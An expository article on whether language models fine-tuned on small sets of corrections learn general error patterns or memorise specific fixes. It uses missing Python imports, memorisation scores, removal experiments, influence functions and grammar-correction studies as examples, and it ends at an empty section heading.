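# Whether language models learn general error patterns or memorise specific fixes from small sets of corrections

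## Error patterns, specific fixes and the example of the missing import

When a language model keeps making the same mistake, its developers can train it further on, say, a few hundred corrected examples of that mistake. The model may memorise the corrections and get only those cases right, or it may learn the pattern behind them and also get right cases that the training never included.

An error pattern is a condition under which a model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, together with the kind of change that corrects it. A specific fix is the exact correction of one faulty output. Computer code is convenient for studying the difference because a compiler or tests can often show whether an output is faulty. The difference also costs money in code, because a model trained on an old version of a software library keeps writing the old commands. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point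 out in *Mind the Gaps* that the defect recurs in every tool built on that model.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model writes in tokens, which are short runs of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *No More Import Errors* (Kitsios, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, often the most probable, and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The model therefore makes mistakes one token at a time. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-OSS-120B had written `from django.db.migrations import serialize` and gave a probability of 0.77 to a line break, which would finish the statement, although that module contains nothing called `serialize`.

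A model learns these probabilities during pretraining. Developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over an enormous body of text until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a much smaller, chosen dataset.

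Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ it uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 between them. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original. Thinking Machines found that LoRA, with the right settings, performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It is tempting to think that so small an addition must hold a rule, having no room for a list. That doesn't follow. Even at rank 1, LoRA on an 8-billion-weight Llama model trains about 3 million numbers, which is probably plenty for a few hundred short corrections.

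### What training on a correction rewards

A correction example pairs a task or a faulty output with the corrected output. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) uses examples that contain a corrupted program, an instruction to fix it and the correct program, in that order. Only the correct program contributes to the training loss. Other datasets use a description of the task instead of a faulty program. Examples with faulty programs train a model to repair code it is shown, while those with task descriptions train it to write correct code from the start, and a model that gets better at one may not get better at the other.

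In both cases the usual training objective is the same. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives it in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^*_t$ is the $t$-th token of the corrected output, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and all the earlier correct tokens. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 0.02 to the first token of a corrected program and 0.99 to each of the remaining 200. The first token contributes 3.9 to the loss, and the other 200 together contribute 2.0. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.9, its contribution drops to 0.1.

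The standard loss gives every token equal weight. *FGIT* (2025) criticises this and gives extra weight to the tokens that separate right code from wrong. *GFT* (2026) interprets the same training as a reward scheme in which the reward is one if an output matches the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise, with a further weighting that favours improbable outputs. In this view, an equally good correction written differently gets no reward.

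More importantly, the loss contains no term for the condition under which a correction applies. A model can reach the same low loss on an example by memorising "this program begins with this line" or by learning when such a line is necessary. To tell which it has done, researchers need either held-out cases, which are test cases kept out of the training data, or a memorisation score, which measures how far the chance of a correct answer on a training case falls when they remove that case and retrain.

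A model can even reach a low loss without correcting the code. In *Syntax Is Not Enough*, Samant (2025) fine-tuned a small model on 52,364 pairs of faulty and corrected Java methods, and the validation loss fell to 0.076. Of the ten outputs Samant inspected, eight reproduced the faulty code word for word and none matched the correct version. Since most tokens of a corrected method also appear in the faulty one, copying is an easy way to reach a low loss. Ten outputs are a very small sample, the model had only 60.5 million weights, and the dataset replaced the names in the code with placeholders, which hides many bugs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often larger models do this, but it does show that a low loss alone doesn't establish that a model has learned to correct errors.

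### A program that lacks one line

Here is a short Python program with a fault:

```python
record = {"name": "Ada", "born": 1815}
text = json.dumps(record)
print(text)
```

The second line uses `json`, a module (a ready-made collection of functions) that converts data to text. Python supplies the module but makes it available only to programs that ask for it, and this one never does. It stops with a `NameError`, because `json` means nothing to it. The specific fix is to add one line at the top:

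```python
import json
```

The error pattern is more general. It applies when a program uses any module without importing it, and the fix is to import that module. Ordinary software can apply this rule. According to the Python documentation's *What's New In Python 3.12*, the interpreter may now suggest an import when the unknown name belongs to a standard module, as in "Did you forget to import 'sys'?"

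Developers who fine-tune a model on this one fix, or on several fixes that all concern `json`, could see any of the following results.

| What the tuned model does | Example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the same program | The three lines above | The specific fix; storage alone would explain it |
| Adds `import json` to a new program | A different task that reads a `json` file | A narrow pattern, tied to one module |
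| Imports a module absent from the corrections | A program that uses `csv` without importing it | The missing-import pattern |
| Corrects other undeclared names | A program that adds to `total` before giving it a value | A wider pattern than the corrections contained |
| Adds imports where the program needs none | A program that only adds two numbers | Over-application, a fault and not a success |

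A model can correct the training program whether it has learned the pattern or only memorised the fix, so this doesn't count as learning the pattern. Adding `import json` to a new program counts in part, because the model has applied a known fix in a new setting, but it may have learned only to put that line at the top of programs containing `json.`. To show that it has learned the missing-import pattern, the model must add imports for modules that weren't in the corrections. Fixing undeclared variables would require it to generalise further. Python reports them with the same `NameError`, but the fix is to give the variable a value, so a model that leaves them alone may still have learned the pattern for imports.

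Over-application, where a model learns the change without its condition, can also produce good test results. A model that puts `import json` at the top of every program will pass any test made of new programs that need `json`. One that opens every program with the same twenty popular imports will seem to have learned about modules absent from the corrections. Either result counts as success only if the model also leaves programs that need no import unchanged, and only if it does better than the original model. The comparison with the original matters because pretraining includes many correct import lines, and a model that never omitted `import csv` in the first place has learned nothing about `csv` from a `json` fix.

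Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) set a standard for repairs before this example, in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*. They asked that a repaired model improve on the collected failures and on similar future cases while keeping its performance on everything else. Their method deletes the influence of harmful training data instead of adding corrections, but the standard also applies to corrections.

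Even the result in the first row of the table is harder to achieve when the request is reworded. Gu and colleagues repaired code models one failing task at a time, by changing a small set of internal connections, and then reworded the task. A repair fitted to one phrasing depends on the internal activity that phrasing produces, so they fitted each repair to four phrasings at once. On average, the repaired models solved 66.7% of the tasks at the first attempt, against 20.1% without repair. This tested the same tasks in different words, rather than new programs with the same kind of fault.

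### How often models leave out imports

This matters because models don't make mistakes at random, and missing imports are among their most common mistakes. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice*, examined 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems in four languages. With plain prompting, missing imports made up 56.6% of compilation errors in C++, 35.5% in C, 20.5% in Rust and 8.1% in Java. One C++ program, for example, used the number type `uint32_t` without including `<cstdint>`, the file that defines it. These percentages are shares of errors, not of programs, and they differ by language because C and C++ require an explicit include for nearly everything, whereas Java and Rust load their most common tools automatically.

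Several details of the study bear on what a correction would have to change:

- Difficulty is not the cause. Missing imports formed a larger share of errors on the easiest problems (38.9%) than on the hardest (25.7%).
- The models could often supply the missing line. Once they received feedback on a failed program, the missing import persisted in only 19.6% of cases, although most of the revised programs still failed their tests for other reasons.
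- Asking models to reason step by step before writing cut the share in C++ from 56.6% to 40.7%, and the number of missing imports fell from 3,795 to about 2,400. One plausible explanation is that the import line comes first, before the model has written the code that needs it.
- The code-specialised version of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model made 970 compilation errors in C++ where the general version made 2,486, yet missing imports accounted for just over half in both. Specialisation in code seems to have thinned out the errors without changing their kind.

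An automatic classifier sorted the errors, and it fully agreed with human labels on 84% to 91% of a checked sample of compilation errors. The study leaves out the most recent leading models. The pattern is also not universal. In C++, GPT-oss:120b, the newest of the seven models, made only one missing-import error, while such errors made up 93.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's total. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be a cause, such as contest submissions saved without their include lines. This is a guess, but human code gives it some support. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that import errors make up 61.2% of the error-type issues in Python notebooks written by people.

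That comparison doesn't include Python, the language of the running example. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, checked 100 Python files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written with fast-changing libraries. Of the 228 import-related errors, 79 were missing imports, which occurred in 54 of the files. The files also contained 11 unused imports, so anyone testing for over-application can't assume that a model added no unneeded imports before it was corrected.

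More recent models still make import errors, though not always by forgetting an import. Kitsios and colleagues found import errors in 18 of 103 Java tests written by GPT-5.2. In those tests, the model imported things that did not exist in the project, which needs a different correction from a missing import.

Wider surveys also find that errors cluster into a few types, though some of the clustering comes from how researchers label errors. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a 2024 result that two Python error types, `AssertionError` and `NameError`, account for 86.35% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. A missing import produces a `NameError`. An `AssertionError` usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer, so the label can cover many unrelated mistakes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which classified the failures of 83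 models on 35 datasets, adds that model families have distinct error patterns.

### PALLA: describing a model's errors from a small sample

A stricter test is whether a description based on some of a model's failures also fits failures outside that sample. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) built an algorithm called PALLA that tries to find such descriptions. It passes a model's outputs to an automatic checker, such as a compiler, which separates valid from invalid ones and gives a reason for each failure. PALLA then groups the failures by reason. For each group, a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, uses valid and invalid outputs to write short Python functions, called prefix filters, that flag an unfinished output if it has gone wrong or is about to.

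PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches failures from its group and wrongly flags no more than 1% of valid outputs. It sends a rejected filter back to GPT-5.4-mini with the reason, up to a fixed number of retries. PALLA runs the procedure three times because blocking one error can reveal others.

The filters can be very simple. One, for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model writing in the compiler language MLIR, rejects three operators that do not exist in MLIR. It triggers on 35.0% of that model's errors. Another filter targets the opposite of the missing import. It stops a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model from putting import declarations inside its TypeScript solutions, where they don't belong, and it triggered 543 times in testing.

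All of these rules operate outside the model. When a filter triggers, the sampling program discards the attempt, rules out that continuation and tries again, without changing the model's weights. PALLA is therefore evidence that errors recur in a form that a few examples can describe, but not that fine-tuning would store that description in the weights. Because its weights were unchanged, the small Qwen model kept generating the same errors for the sampler to reject, and needed 914.1% more tokens per TypeScript sample with filters in place.

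Kim and colleagues tested the method on five models and four kinds of task. For TypeScript and dialogue summaries, they tested filtered generation on problems and dialogues they had not used to learn the filters. For MLIR and molecules, where every output answers the same general request, they sampled new outputs. The catch rate below is the share of a model's invalid, unfiltered outputs that its filters detect.

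| Task | Outputs per learning round | Lowest and highest catch rate | Average on own failures | Average on other models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions | 50 | 49.2% (Llama 8B) to 84.8% (Qwen 14B) | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Molecules | 100 | 44.9% (Qwen 1.5B) to 74.3% (Gemma 12B) | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Summaries without private data | 500 | 55.6% (Gemma 12B) to 95.3% (Qwen 1.5B) | 83.4% | 68.1% |
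| TypeScript functions | 500 | 4.0% (Gemma 12B) to 99.3% (Qwen 1.5B) | 68.6% | 65.3% |

The 4.0% is not as poor as it looks, because Gemma's TypeScript compiled 95.0% of the time without any help, which left 25 failures to learn from. The small Qwen model, by contrast, failed very often and in much the same way each time. With filters, it solved 29 of 50 new TypeScript problems at least once in ten tries, up from 16, so the filters were not just steering it towards trivial programs that compile.

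In most cases, a few filters accounted for many of the failures caught. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model had 20 filters for MLIR, which together caught 74.2% of its failures, and the three most active caught 51.7%. All 20 missed the remaining quarter. Filters of this kind may be unable to catch some errors because they check the output before it is complete.

As the last column of the table shows, filters learned from one model in MLIR and molecules missed most of the failures of the others, even between Qwen models of different sizes. All five models leaked names in summaries, and the filters for those leaks transferred well. The high TypeScript figure overstates transfer because one filter rejects any answer that begins with blank space. For the small Qwen model, that nearly always meant an empty answer, but Gemma often starts good programs that way. Corrections gathered from one model's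 failures may likewise target mistakes that another model doesn't make.

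## Testing for memorisation by removing training examples

If developers fine-tune a model on 40 corrections and it then gets all 40 right, that is no evidence that it has learned a pattern, because neural networks can fit training examples that contain no pattern. Feldman (2019) gives an example in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* When researchers replace the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with random ones, the same algorithms still reproduce the labels of over 90% of the training photographs. A random label has no connection to its photograph, so the network must have memorised it.

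The usual remedy is to test the model on held-out cases. That is necessary, but a good result can still mislead.

### Why a held-out test can mislead

A held-out case may be almost the same as a training case. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for single training images that strongly affected the network's answer on a single test image. When a training image raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or photos from the same session. Code has the same problem. If developers write 50 faulty programs from one template and hold out ten at random, a model that has memorised the corrected template will pass on those ten. Holding out whole templates and modules is safer.

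The model may also have known the answer before fine-tuning. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, note that makers of code models rarely disclose their training data and that many standard benchmarks are public, so a model may have already seen a case that is absent from the fine-tuning data. They couldn't retrain the models they studied, so they made small changes to the inputs and recorded the largest drop in performance, reasoning that a model relying on memorised answers would do much worse after changes that a person would ignore. StarCoder's sensitivity to these changes reached 0.8 on one set of programming problems, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks.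 Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also be sensitive because it never learned the material properly, so their method can suggest memorisation but can't prove it.

Retrained models can also differ by chance. Training starts from partly random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same dataset can yield different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. If one model passes 34 of 40 held-out cases and another passes 30, the order of the examples may be the cause. Tanno and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid retraining when repairing a model, since the new model may differ drastically from the original.

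### The memorisation score

A removal experiment, which compares models trained with and without an example, deals with these problems more directly. Feldman's formal definition of the memorisation score is built on this comparison:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \; - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $A$ is the training procedure, and $h$ is a model it produces. The $i$-th example consists of an input $x_i$ and its correct answer $y_i$, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, so each is the share of many training runs whose model answers $x_i$ correctly. For code, it makes sense to count any program that passes the tests as correct, since many different programs can solve the same task.

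Feldman suggests calling an example memorised if its score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5. The average score equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new cases from the same source. If a model gets 95% of its training cases right and 60% of new ones, the average score should be about 0.35, and the individual scores show which examples make up the gap.

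Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the definition to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measuring success by the share of tokens predicted correctly. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Among the news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two articles about stock options, which used the same template and differed only in the company and figures, scored 0.04 each. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, a 2026 paper, still uses this definition.

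A low score doesn't prove that a model has learned a general rule. Removing one of the stock-option articles changes little because many near-copies remain, and the models may have memorised the template. Similarly, 12 corrections that all add `import json` would each score low even if the model had memorised that line. Scores can also be low because a model learned little from an example. Zhang and colleagues found low scores for the hardest texts, which the models predicted badly even after training on them.

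Estimating the score directly with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 retrainings per example, or about five million for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang reduced the number of training runs by training models on random subsets containing 70% of the data and then, for each example, comparing the models whose subset included it with those whose subset didn't. Every model contributes to the score of every example, so 2,000 models were enough for ImageNet.

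By their error bound, about 480 fine-tuning runs, each on a random 28 of the 40 corrections, would be enough to estimate all 40 scores to within that standard deviation. This is feasible when each run takes minutes. Training on random subsets slightly changes what the score measures. If 12 of the 40 corrections concern imports, the score measures the effect of adding one of them when seven or eight of the others are present on average, whereas the original definition measures its effect when all 11 others are present.

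Feldman and Zhang also tried training an image network on the full dataset, then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 examples with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099, because the other layers had already learned from the examples that the experiment was supposed to remove. Removing a correction from a fine-tuning set has the same limitation. The pretraining data may contain the same line of code thousands of times, in which case the score measures only what fine-tuning added.

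### Why memorising rare cases can help accuracy

Feldman argues that memorising is often the best a learner can do, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Many datasets have a long tail of kinds of case so rare that the training set contains only one example of each. If nothing else in the data predicts the answer to such an example, the learner can either memorise it or get it wrong. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never recur. Others represent kinds of case that each make up about one in $n$ of all future cases, where $n$ is the size of the training set, and memorising these examples improves accuracy. The learner can't tell from a single example which sort it has, so it does best to memorise them all.

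Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rate rises if it doesn't memorise. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the $k$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/k$), about 17% of the examples will be the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is around 15% in a problem with ten classes.

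This theoretical model assumes that a learner can't do well on a kind of case until it has seen an example. Feldman and Zhang found support for it in real networks. On ImageNet, removing the roughly 32% of examples with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

The result was more striking on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of photographs. Removing the memorised training images that had strongly helped particular test images cut accuracy on those test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. This drop accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy. Most of these test images had depended on a single training image each.

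Memorisation and success on new cases can therefore go together, provided the new case is close enough to the memorised one. Suppose one of the 40 corrections concerns a renamed function in an obscure library. The other 39 can't teach the model the new name, so it has to memorise it, and the fix will then be useful in every later program that calls the function. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of features. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorising can hurt when many of the labels are wrong. A batch of corrections that includes several bad fixes could cause this problem. The survey also cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

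### Removing a whole group

The memorisation score removes one example at a time, which is a poor way to find out what several similar examples teach together. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, describe the difficulty: removing one point from a cluster may hardly change the model, while removing the whole cluster changes it a lot. The definition extends easily. For a group $G$ of training examples and any test case $z$, the effect of the group is

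$$\Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h \text{ solves } z] \; - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus G)}[h \text{ solves } z].$$

If $G$ contains only example $i$ and $z$ is also example $i$, this quantity equals the memorisation score. For studying error patterns, it is more useful to let $G$ be all the corrections of one kind and $z$ a held-out case of that kind.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, developers fine-tune a model on 40 corrections. Twelve supply missing imports, and the others fix unrelated faults, including one error that occurs only once. Fine-tuning raises the model's success rate on held-out programs that need an import from 25% to 85%. The developers then retrain the model many times, each time without some of the corrections, and average the results.

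| Corrections removed | Tested on | Success with them | Success without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One import fix | The program it corrects | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| The fix for the one-off error | The program it corrects | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| All 12 import fixes | Held-out programs that need an import | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The import fix has a memorisation score of only 0.10. When retrained without it, the model still corrects that program 85% of the time. This matches its success rate on the held-out programs, as expected, since the program is now held out too. If the model had only stored its 12 fixes, removing one should have lowered its success on that program to about the original 25%.

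The one-off fix scores 0.90, so the model's success on that program depends almost entirely on having trained on it. The other 39 corrections don't teach the fix, but training on it might still help the model with other programs. To find out, the developers would need to test the model on a second program with the same error.

Removing all 12 import fixes lowers held-out success to 0.30, close to where the model started. The import fixes therefore account for 0.55 of the 0.60 gain, and the other 28 corrections for at most 0.05, which may be noise. This rules out that the model already knew what to do and only needed practice at correcting programs of any sort.

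If all 12 fixes and all the held-out programs concern `json`, however, the model may have learned only the narrow pattern for that module. A sharper test would remove only the fixes for one module, such as `csv`, and use programs that need `csv`. If success stays high, the model must have generalised from the fixes for other modules or already been able to handle `csv` before training on any fixes.

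### What a sound test needs

Any model might do worse after losing 12 of its 40 corrections because it has less training data. To check for this, the developers should do a second run that removes 12 corrections chosen at random from the 28 unrelated to imports. (Choosing from all 40 would also remove three or four import fixes.) If held-out import success stays near 0.85 in that run, the smaller training set does not explain a drop in the first. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used removal to study how models learn grammar, went further by matching each removed sentence with a random one of the same length and similar word frequency.

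Their design is also a good example of how to handle chance. They trained five reference models from different starting weights. Each retrained model had the same starting weights, data order and settings as its reference, so the removed data was the only intended difference. With five pairs, the lowest p-value possible in the exact test that Dai and colleagues used is 1/32, or about 0.03, which requires all five to differ in the same direction. Four pairs would give 1/16 at best, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effect. The number of test cases matters too. With 20 held-out programs and a true success rate of 85%, the measured rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

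Dai and colleagues used one set of cases to choose what to remove and a separate set to measure the effect. Developers who pick out "import-related" corrections by looking at test programs should likewise measure the effect on different programs, or they may choose a group that matters only for the programs they looked at.

The test also needs the two checks from the `json` example. The first is the original model's score, which was 25%, so a final score of 30% means almost all of the gain is gone. The second is to test the model on programs that need no import. This is necessary because removing the 12 fixes would also remove a habit of adding imports everywhere, which would produce the same table.

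Even then, a small drop is hard to interpret. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported a set of facts, mainly those that mentioned both of a fact's entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The second model's accuracy on those facts was 3.2 points lower than the first's 20.5%. The filter may have missed some wordings, or the model may have guessed from related text. Some answers improved because a competing answer had been removed. Without Warsaw, for example, the model could pick Prague as the Czech capital. They used one random seed, so part of this may be chance. A filter on corrections could similarly miss an import fix in another category, such as a program whose listed fault is a wrong loop but whose corrected version also adds an import line.

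### A removal that ended recall of email addresses

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) exposed memorisation in a fine-tuned language model by removing training examples. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on the result. After every tenth of the training, they saved the model and gave it 25,000 short prompts to see which addresses it would write out. They also checked that, before fine-tuning, the model didn't produce the addresses when given the same prompts.

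The model didn't produce some addresses soon after training on them, but did produce them later, after training on other text. To find out why, Borkar and colleagues went back to the model saved just before each address appeared. They removed any text that overlapped with the names in the address from the next stretch of training data, then trained again. Only 10 of the 177 addresses still appeared.

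They removed the later text that shared pieces of the addresses, but not the passages that contained the addresses themselves. The model had evidently retained something from seeing each address once, but needed the overlapping text to reproduce it. Corrections could work the same way. A model might reproduce a memorised fix only because other training programs contain the same names, so a test that removed those programs would make the fix seem to disappear.

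The result of 167 out of 177 is a little weaker than it looks, because this kind of recall is easily disrupted anyway. In a separate test with four addresses, Borkar and colleagues replaced the later text with fresh text chosen at random, and the addresses resurfaced in only 35.7% of trials. Recall therefore failed nearly two-thirds of the time without any filtering by name. With the filter, it failed 94% of the time, though four addresses are too few for an exact comparison.

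They also found that when they deleted the addresses the model had revealed and fine-tuned the original model again, it revealed new ones. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had the same effect. Five models retrained with nothing deleted revealed fewer, so this wasn't just variation between runs. The first model had already given the newly revealed addresses fairly high probability. Developers who remove 12 import fixes should therefore also retest the other 28 corrections, since the model may now memorise some of those more strongly.

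### Influence functions: estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a model hundreds of times is feasible for 40 corrections but not for a pretraining corpus. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning.

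The idea is to change the weight of one training example slightly and calculate how the model's parameters would respond. In an average over $n$ examples each has weight $1/n$, so removing example $z$ means changing its weight by $-1/n$. If the response is roughly a straight line over that range, the change in loss on a test case is

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

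Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those after retraining without $z$. The two gradients (the $\nabla$ terms) describe how the losses on the test case and the training example change as the parameters move. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the other examples constrain the parameters less. A positive result means removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example was helping.

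The formula assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point exactly. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions. Neural networks don't meet them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that $H$ may have no inverse and that developers usually stop training before the minimum. $H$ would also be very large, with 9 trillion entries even for a small LoRA addition with 3 million parameters, so researchers use approximations.

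In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain why influence function estimates match retraining so poorly in neural networks. Most of the mismatch arises because retraining from scratch can settle on quite different parameters, and because retraining a model that stopped early partly measures the effect of more training. Errors in the calculation account for less of it. Influence functions come much closer to estimating how the model would change if it gave less weight to one example while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to what they were. Bae and colleagues argue that this is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, but it shouldn't be reported as the memorisation score, which is a different quantity.

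Estimating the effect of removing a group is a further problem, because the standard method adds up the effects of removing each member. Suppose that removing any one of the 12 import fixes lowers held-out success by 0.01. The sum predicts a fall of 0.12, but removing all 12 in the hypothetical example lowered it by 0.55. Koh and colleagues tested this method on simple linear classifiers, using groups that contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The sums ranked the groups very well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect.

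Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how the members act together:

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top} u_G + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_G^{\top} H_f\, u_G, \qquad u_G = \sum_{z \in G} H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $f$ is the test loss and $H_f$ its curvature. The first part is the usual sum. The second covers every pairing within the group, 144 of them for 12 fixes if each fix also pairs with itself. Where $f$ curves upwards, similar examples make this part positive, so the predicted harm grows faster than the number removed. On six combinations of dataset and model, the new estimate tracked real retraining substantially better than the sum did. The largest network in that comparison was a small image classifier, so this isn't evidence about language models.

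For language models, Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the examples with the highest influence were the ones that a removal experiment had shown to matter. The match was weak for facts. At best, about a third of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact contained both of the fact's entities. In the Wikipedia model, one of the approximations of influence mostly picked out sentences that mentioned only one entity. An influence ranking is therefore best used to find candidates for removal. Dai and colleagues used it this way when they picked the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the grammatical construction in question and retrained without them to see whether they mattered.

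## Grammar correction: known fixes in new sentences and unseen fixes of the same kind

Grammar correction allows the same comparison as the `json` and `csv` example, with words in place of modules. A model trained to change "run" to "runs" may or may not also change "smile" to "smiles", a pair absent from its training. In *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, Mita and Yanaka (2021) tested for this difference. They call a pair such as "run/runs" an "error correction pattern", but it is a specific fix for the broader error pattern of subject-verb agreement.

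They trained a Transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) from scratch, so it had seen only the data they gave it. Better systems already started from pretrained models, but nobody could say which fixes those models had seen in pretraining.

### Synthetic and real sentences

For the synthetic data, Mita and Yanaka wrote a small artificial grammar with 15 words each for nouns, adjectives, adverbs and two kinds of verb. They used it to generate 50,000 pairs of faulty and correct sentences, such as "Every white dog run quickly" and its correction, for each of five error types. The unseen fixes used words the model had already seen, so only the fix itself was new.

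The real data came from about two million sentence pairs in a collection of learners' writing. After an automatic tool had labelled the errors, Mita and Yanaka put fixes that occurred repeatedly into the training set and fixes that occurred only once into the unseen test. This left between 18,779 and 68,002 sentence pairs per error type. Besides being unseen, the test fixes were harder because a fix that occurs only once in so large a collection probably involves a rare word or an odd mistake. A model trained from scratch may hardly know the word. Mita and Yanaka treat the real data as a supplementary comparison because they couldn't strictly control its vocabulary.

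The score is $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's changes that are right, with recall $R$, the share of errors it corrects:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{(1+0.5^2)\,P\,R}{0.5^2\,P + R}.$$

The measure gives more weight to precision than to recall. A model with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 66.7, while one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 44.4. Applying a fix where it doesn't belong therefore lowers the score more than leaving an error alone. A wrong replacement for a real error counts against the model twice, as a bad change and as an error it failed to correct.

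| Error type | Synthetic, known fixes | Synthetic, unseen fixes | Real, known fixes | Real, unseen fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 99.61 | 46.05 | 87.84 | 6.28 |
| Verb form | 99.17 | 56.93 | 86.36 | 6.28 |
| Word order | 99.09 | 84.00 | 74.89 | 9.25 |
| Word formation ("quick" for "quickly") | 98.44 | 29.35 | 87.77 | 3.83 |
| Noun number | 97.47 | 65.55 | 83.75 | 12.49 |

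Mita and Yanaka conclude that the model failed to generalise. This is hard to dispute on the real data, although some of the drop must be due to the rarity of the unseen fixes. The conclusion seems too harsh for the synthetic data, where the model scored 46.05 on unseen agreement fixes. A model that had only stored word pairs should have scored close to zero, so this one had learned part of the pattern and relied on stored fixes for the rest.

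On the synthetic data, performance fell least for word order errors, by about 15 points. To correct "White every dog ran", a model only has to move words already in the sentence, whereas to correct an agreement error it has to supply a different form of a word.

Complicated sentences don't explain the poor results on real data. Even when the target error was the only one in the sentence, the score for unseen agreement fixes was only 9.95, compared with 5.78 when there were other errors too.

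### Detecting an error and correcting it

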